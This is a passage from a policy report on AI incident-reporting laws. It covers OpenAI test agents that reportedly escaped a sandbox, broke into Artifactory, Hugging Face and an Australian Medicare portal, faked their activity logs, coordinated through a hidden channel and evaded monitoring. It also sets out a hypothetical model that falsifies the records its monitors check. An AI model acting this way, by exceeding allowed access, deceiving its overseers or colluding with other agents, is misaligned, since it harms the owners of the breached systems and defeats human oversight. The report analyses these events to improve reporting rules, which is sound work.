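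JFrog praised OpenAI for reporting the flaws "immediately." That is fair measured from July 5, when responders understood what had happened, because OpenAI first contacted JFrog the next day. But agents had first reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory on May 26, 41 days before that report, and the praise is less fair if the delay is counted from then. A company can report a flaw promptly only if the staff who see odd behavior recognize it as a sign of a flaw in someone else's product.

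John Lindsay of OpenAI testified at a hearing in August that there was no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face customers' data. According to the technical report, agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account and copied rows from private datasets. The two statements are compatible, but state breach laws can apply to a single person's record, so someone may have had to send notices even if access was not broad.

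### Cal OES's view that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold"

On August 10, two California Assembly committees questioned Jonathan Snow, who leads the homeland security division of Cal OES. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow gave no number but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a required report. He acknowledged that the state knew about the recent incidents because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

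Snow did not explain which part of the definition the intrusion failed to meet. The simplest explanation is that nobody was hurt, since loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Bauer-Kahan described the test as a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but those figures belong to the separate category of catastrophic risk.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers only deception of the developer in a test designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so if its agents also deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, the exclusion arguably would not apply.

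There is some evidence that the agents were deceptive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found a channel that some of them had set up to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. To count as a critical safety incident, the deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get test answers and did limited damage. The opposing argument is that models able to escape, coordinate by the hundreds and take control of another company's servers could do much worse with a different goal.

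METR's findings came out in late August, after Snow had testified, so Cal OES may have reached its view without them. Its position does not seem to have changed. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES regular assessments of internal risk, as O'Melveny notes, and Cal OES could still have learned about the intrusion from those. Because the prototype was an internal model, OpenAI's next assessment should have taken the intrusion into account. Snow also told the committees that his office had begun briefing developers on their reporting duties and was writing procedures for serious AI incidents.

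### The other US deadlines

None of the other US regimes clearly required a report from OpenAI either:

- **RAISE Act:** New York's law was not yet in force, and it uses California's definition. The wider list that New York repealed in 2026 included critical failures of technical controls, which would probably have covered the escape.
- **CIRCIA:** Its deadlines have not begun. If they had, Hugging Face would probably have had to report the intrusion, provided that the final rule covered it. OpenAI might have had to report the compromise of its own systems, although it could have argued that its own authorized test had caused it.
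- **Item 1.05:** Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had listed shares. JFrog does, but the agents attacked a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran, not JFrog's own systems. On the published facts, JFrog had a flawed product but no cybersecurity incident of its own to disclose on Form 8-K.
- **State breach laws:** Stolen access tokens and test material are not the kinds of personal data these laws protect. If a private dataset had contained, for example, names with medical records, Hugging Face would have had to ensure that the people affected received notice.

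CIRCIA would have put the most pressure on the embargo. If OpenAI had reasonably believed on July 19 that it had suffered a reportable incident, it would have had to give CISA a description of the exploited flaws by July 22, five days before JFrog had a public fix. Europe's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities began only in September. If it had applied in July, JFrog would have had to decide whether an AI agent in a test counts as a malicious actor.

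OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion the day after linking it to its agents, faster than any of these laws would have required. A legal deadline would have made a difference only if the earlier warnings had triggered it. If a 72-hour limit had started on July 5, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken over Artifactory, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

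A state office could have done little with such a report in three days. Preparing it might have helped OpenAI more. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and whoever wrote the report would have had to explain what the agents were doing and why it was safe to resume the tests.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

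OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' role on the day it found the connection. In a separate intrusion in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

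OpenAI may have discovered the Medicare breach late. On July 28, it wrote that its review was finding a few cases of models using exposed credentials on other services, and that it would notify the owners directly. If that review uncovered the Medicare breach, much of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to detect it sooner. But if OpenAI already knew about the breach in July, late discovery would not explain why the government heard nothing until September.

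An embargo would have been a poor reason to delay telling the government. The government could have protected its portal without publishing anything, and telling the operator of a breached system doesn't require disclosing the flaw to anyone else.

The case also exposes a gap in reporting laws. Breach laws in Australia and the United States mainly place duties on organizations that hold the data, and CIRCIA places them on the organization attacked. These organizations cannot report an intrusion they have not noticed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties on the AI developer, but neither requires it to tell the company or government whose systems its model has entered.

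### Investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. IST reports that a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records and that a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked the company for a briefing. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

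In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC subpoena can cover far more than an incident report, including internal messages about the warnings in May and June. Federal law generally exempts such subpoenaed material from public-records requests, so any details of unfixed flaws should stay private.

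These inquiries matter because the main outside review did not cover what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. Mission Local reports that the review covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first signs in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and responded.

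The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for resources. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This does not make the findings wrong, and the reviewers did publish evidence unfavorable to OpenAI. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also decide which questions reviewers may not investigate.

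### Proposals to change SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, so that developers notice serious incidents such as break-ins. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

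A year earlier, OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Gavin Newsom on the company's behalf to treat developers as complying with state law if they followed certain federal or international frameworks. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could burden smaller competitors, but accepted that they might be necessary.

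Monitoring would address the failure OpenAI describes in its report. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But monitoring alone would not have made the intrusion reportable. Unless lawmakers also change the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a similar escape within minutes and still not have to report it to Cal OES.

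Others want to revisit the thresholds. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that the law leaves "gaping holes" in what the state learns about serious cyberattacks. Snow said that his office was evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if changes were needed. Guru asked whether the computing threshold was still right, because one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model. Lowering that threshold would bring more models under the law but would not remove the injury requirement.

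State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have shown whether OpenAI acted properly on the early warnings. The legislature has since passed SB 813, which directs the state to certify independent organizations to test frontier models by January 2028. These organizations could make reviews less dependent on a developer's invitation, but the bill does not cover incident reports.

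Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the intrusion as a reason for it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of loss of control and of models hiding their actions from monitoring, even when no injury occurred. But it would exempt events during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the intrusion began in such a test. The draft dates from July 13, before anyone had publicly disclosed the attack.

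Developers should be free to provoke dangerous behavior in a test without filing a report each time, so the exemption makes sense for behavior that stays inside the test. It is much harder to justify once a model has entered someone else's systems. A narrower exemption could end at that point, whatever the purpose of the test and whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers could report such an intrusion without revealing an unfixed flaw, since OpenAI's July 21 post explained what its models had done without naming Artifactory.

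## One event, several filings: a worked example and the attempts to reduce duplication

None of the US reporting laws clearly applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, but a different event in 2027 could start most of their deadlines on the same morning. The example below and all its figures are hypothetical.

### A hypothetical flaw under a 90-day embargo

On Monday, February 1, 2027, a researcher writes privately to a frontier developer with US-listed shares. She has found that certain long tasks lead one of its deployed models to falsify the activity records that the developer's monitors check. The developer agrees to a 90-day embargo, which ends on May 2.

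At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, the developer's staff learn that the model has done this during ordinary work for customers. While hiding its activity, it also sent some customers' personal data to strangers. The staff already have enough evidence to believe that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk.

| Filing | Due in 2027 | Days of embargo left | What the date assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
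| New York, to the DFS office | March 4, 9 a.m. | 59 | The 72 hours run from the staff's reasonable belief, not from a later committee decision |
| Illinois, to two state offices | March 4, 9 a.m. | 59 | The same |
| CIRCIA, to CISA | March 4, 9 a.m. | 59 | The final rule is in force and covers the developer, and the data loss is substantial |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | March 9 | 54 | The developer decides on March 3 that the incident is material, and the Attorney General grants no delay |
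| California, to Cal OES | March 16 | 47 | March 1 is the day of discovery |
| Breach notices to residents of New York and California | March 31 | 32 | The strangers obtained names with medical details, and neither the police nor unfinished repairs justify a delay |

All six deadlines fall before the embargo ends. The table also assumes that the developer operates the model in all three states and that the deception did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The 24-hour rules do not apply because nobody is in imminent danger. The leaked data belongs to the developer, not to a business customer. The example leaves out foreign rules.

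The CIRCIA date is the least certain. The White House review can last until December 30, and major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication. A rule published on December 30 could take effect as early as February 28, one day before the developer's discovery, but CISA could choose a later date.

There are more recipients than rows. Three New York state offices also receive breach notices. California's attorney general would receive a sample notice by April 15 if the letters went to more than 500 Californians on March 31. At least ten government offices would receive an account of the same event, not counting any notified under breach laws in the other 47 states.

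The embargo might not last that long. If the finder learned of the event on March 1 and cut the embargo to seven days, as Project Zero does for flaws under attack, it would end on March 8, the day before the Form 8-K is due. Only the three 72-hour reports would then be due during the embargo. But the model's own misbehavior is not an attack in the usual sense, so a finder might reasonably keep the original date. Either way, the developer would be wise to call her before March 9 so that she doesn't learn from a public filing that the flaw she reported has already caused harm.

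### How honest filings come to disagree

The developer's filings could all be accurate and still seem to contradict each other. One reason is that the laws cover different parts of the event. Suppose the model first falsified a record on February 17 and first sent data to a stranger on February 22. The correct date is February 17 for the critical safety incident and February 22 for the breach. A Form 8-K might mention only March 1, when the developer found out. A reader who compared the three filings could suspect that the developer had changed its story.

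"Material" also has two meanings. In the state AI laws it describes an increase in catastrophic risk, and in securities law it describes what a reasonable investor would consider important. The developer could tell New York that its model had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, then tell investors five days later that it expected little loss of revenue. Both statements could be true, but anyone who had read the first would think the second looked evasive.

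The facts also change between the first filing and the last. Suppose the developer knows of 400 affected customers on March 4, 2,600 on March 9 and 3,100 on March 16. By March 31, after removing duplicate accounts, it settles on 2,900. The developer must send CISA such updates and may have to amend its Form 8-K, but amending the state AI reports is optional. If it doesn't, New York's file will permanently show 400 customers, about a seventh of the true number.

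Some deadlines might also start only when the new information arrives. If the staff discovered the deception on March 1 but the data leak only on March 8, the breach notices would be due on April 7. The CIRCIA deadline would probably also start on March 8, because a deception that exposed no data and disrupted nothing might not be a substantial cyber incident. The report to New York would still be due on March 4 and would correctly not mention a leak.

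The filings also serve different readers. Customers need to know which of their data leaked, investors want to know the cost, and CISA needs a description of the weakness. A large company will probably have a different team write each filing, such as its privacy lawyers, securities lawyers, security engineers or safety researchers. Each team may leave out what its readers don't need, and those omissions may look like concealment to someone who reads the other filings.

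Some officials will be able to compare a developer's public and confidential accounts of an incident. New York's attorney general will receive the breach notice directly and may also receive a copy of the critical safety incident report from the DFS office. CISA must share the information in the reports it receives with other federal agencies within 24 hours. In 2024 the SEC penalized four companies for disclosing less about intrusions than they knew, so a developer has reason to worry if its public account is milder than its confidential ones.

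Federal rules have had the same problem for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the causes in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). The rules differ in how they define an incident and in their thresholds, deadlines, triggers and required contents, among other causes.

### Wording that could appear in every filing

The developer can reduce the risk by writing a short common account and using it everywhere. For example:

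> On March 1, 2027, we learned that other people had obtained some of our customers' personal information. One of our AI models had deceived the systems that monitor it, and we have restricted the affected feature while we investigate.

These sentences omit the kind of task that causes the behavior, the monitoring system's name and how the model falsified its records. They also avoid calling the flaw fixed. The developer can use them only if it restricted the feature by March 4. It should also leave out numbers that are likely to change. In Massachusetts, where a company is barred from describing the nature of a breach to residents, the letters could include only the first sentence.

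The common account alone does not satisfy any of the laws. The developer would also have to give the state AI offices its reasons for believing that catastrophic risk had risen, list the types of leaked data in its breach notices, and describe the effects on its business in its Form 8-K. It should put the full description of the weakness only in the report to CISA, which has the strongest legal protection. Dating each fact, as in "as of March 4, we had identified 400 affected customers," would help explain why later filings differ.

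Even with this wording, anyone could learn from March 9 that a way exists to make the model deceive its monitors, 54 days before the finder planned to publish. In the Artifactory case, the comparable period lasted six days. The developer could reveal less by blaming "a software error," but it would then withhold the fact that would probably alarm investors and customers most.

### Letting one federal report satisfy the states

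California and New York each allow a federal report to replace their own. Under SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that tells Cal OES it intends to follow the designated standard satisfies California's reporting duty to the extent that it meets that standard. New York's provision, as set out by the insurance-guidance publisher IRMI, is nearly identical.

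Neither state appears to have designated a federal standard, and no obvious candidate exists. No federal law in force requires companies to report critical safety incidents as such. CIRCIA's 72-hour limit would be strict enough, but the law covers cyber incidents and was written to protect infrastructure in general. It would not cover a model that deceived its developer without damaging any system or exposing any data. The states can also designate guidance, so they don't have to wait for Congress. The Commerce Department, for example, could publish a voluntary reporting standard for the states to adopt.

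A developer that chose this route would violate SB 53 if it failed to meet the designated federal standard. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, for example, a developer that filed on the fifth day would violate the state law, even though California's own limit is 15 days.

New York requires the developer to send the state's office a copy of any report the federal standard requires, at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. California does not require the designated standard to include a report to the state, so Cal OES might receive nothing unless a federal agency passed the report on. Cal OES's annual summary of incidents could then omit some of the most serious ones.

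New York's approach would largely prevent inconsistent filings, because both governments would receive the same text. If the federal standard required follow-up reports, New York would receive those too. The approach is worse for an embargo, because New York would also receive any technical detail in the federal report. A developer that could have given the DFS office a short, plain statement might have to send a full description of the flaw to two governments.

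A separate clause makes the duties in the RAISE Act "cumulative with" duties under other laws, so a developer cannot argue that its report to the DFS office also discharges its duty to notify customers, investors or CISA. A federal report can still satisfy New York's law under the provision on designated standards.

If a suitable federal standard existed in the worked example, the developer would file one federal report and send a copy to New York. It could drop its separate report to Cal OES. It would still have to file the Form 8-K and send the breach notices, since they give investors and customers information that a confidential report does not.

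### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

CIRCIA has an exception for an organization that must already report substantially similar information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. The exception applies only once CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share the reports. No organization is using it yet because CIRCIA's reporting duty has not begun.

The exception would probably not remove any filing from the example. It does not cover reports to states. A Form 8-K goes to a federal agency, but its deadline runs from a different decision, and the form can omit technical details that CISA needs. A developer that handles sensitive information for the Defense Department could benefit more, because defense contractors must already report many cyber incidents within 72 hours. If the department and CISA had an agreement, one report might satisfy both.

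Banks may be among the first to benefit from efforts to reduce duplication. According to GAO, CISA intends to explore ways for financial companies to meet both CIRCIA and their existing rules with a single report. That would depend partly on whether the agencies accept the same facts at the same time. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a small working example in the electricity industry. Power companies can send the reports required by the industry's reliability standards on a form that the Department of Energy already uses. The two sets of rules still have different thresholds, so a company has to decide separately whether each one requires a report.

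A single report would help an embargo mainly by giving the developer fewer documents to write and keep consistent. It might not reduce the number of readers, because the exception depends on the agencies sharing what they receive.

### The slow federal effort to align the rules

In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 52 federal incident-reporting requirements in effect or proposed. Of these, 45 were in effect across 22 agencies, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization*. GAO later counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations as of June 2026, 48 of which required companies to report incidents. Of those 48, 15 were in financial services and seven were in information technology. The two totals do not prove that the number of reporting rules has grown, because GAO used its own search terms and categories and warned that others might not reproduce its results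 exactly. Neither count includes state laws, which account for most of the filings in the worked example.

The 2023 DHS report made eight recommendations, including common definitions, deadlines and triggers. By May 2026, the department had not reported what it had done about them. A forum of federal regulators that informally discussed the problem had been inactive since late 2024. In March 2026, the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to streamline regulation, but by July it had released no plan for carrying out the strategy. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which leads the effort, did not answer GAO's questions.

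Later that July, GAO held a three-hour panel with two representatives each from energy, financial services and health care. Representatives from all three sectors named rules they considered duplicative or conflicting, and most panelists pointed to CIRCIA or the SEC's rules. The representatives said such rules made their jobs much harder (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*). In the financial sector, a single incident might require one report to the credit-union regulator within 72 hours, another to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and a disclosure under the SEC's rules within four business days.

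This is useful evidence of how the rules conflict, but weak evidence of how often they do. GAO chose the six participants from organizations that had already commented on the rules, and none represented an AI developer. According to Ampyx Cyber, GAO used "a few" to mean one or two participants, and it attributed most of its energy findings to "a few" or "one participant." The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* notes that it is unclear how many facilities face overlapping requirements, and that aligning them might lose the benefits of rules written for a particular industry.

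Industry representatives at a September 2025 panel also told GAO that the expected CIRCIA rule could help streamline other rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross made a similar promise a year later, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

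Companies cannot check this promise until the government publishes the rule. In early October, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed alignment with other reporting regimes among the issues companies might raise with the White House. Even if Cairncross is right, CISA cannot change state-law deadlines or make a confidential report count as public disclosure to investors.

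Software may make duplicate filings less work before the government reduces their number. *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (Healey and Pearl, 2026) argues that AI can greatly reduce the cost of complying with overlapping rules, which makes aligning them less important. In the worked example, a model could draft all six kinds of filing from one timeline and flag any dates that did not match. That would save the security team time in the first three days, when it most needs to be investigating.

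The argument is less persuasive for embargoes, because each additional filing, however easy to write, gives more people access to information about the flaw. A developer would also have to choose a model. Sending the details to another company's model could breach the embargo, and using its own might mean relying on the model that had just falsified its records.

### Whether the bills in Congress would add another filing

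The three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that none of them would override stronger state laws. A developer would therefore have to meet any new federal reporting duty as well as its state duties, unless the states accepted the federal report instead.

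The FRONTIER Act is the most likely to add a filing. Representative Jay Obernolte and several colleagues introduced it as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for reporting incidents, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A June draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for three years. That draft might have replaced the state reports with a federal one, but a version that leaves stronger state laws in place would add a seventh row to the table.

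The FRONTIER Act could still reduce duplication if its definition of an incident and its deadline were at least as strict as those of California and New York, because both states could then designate it as the federal standard. New York would then get a copy of the federal report, and California might get nothing. A bill with a looser definition or a longer deadline would probably not qualify, and the developer would have to file all the reports.

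It is less clear whether the other two proposals would require incident reports, but both could reveal an embargoed flaw to the government in other ways. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the developer in the example sought approval for a new model in April, it might have to say whether that model had the same flaw.

The SAFE AI Act appears to be the proposal described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Transformer reports that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator might see the researcher's email in early February, weeks before the developer discovered the incident. Early access could help the government judge whether the developer was responding adequately, but evaluators would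 need confidentiality rules covering unfixed flaws.

Another House bill, from June 2026, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Depending on the bill's final wording, this duty could begin before any harm occurred. If a jailbreak showed that a model could help make biological weapons, the developer might then have to file a federal report on the first day of an embargo. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a report at that point.

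None of these proposals is likely to change the filings due in March 2027. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.
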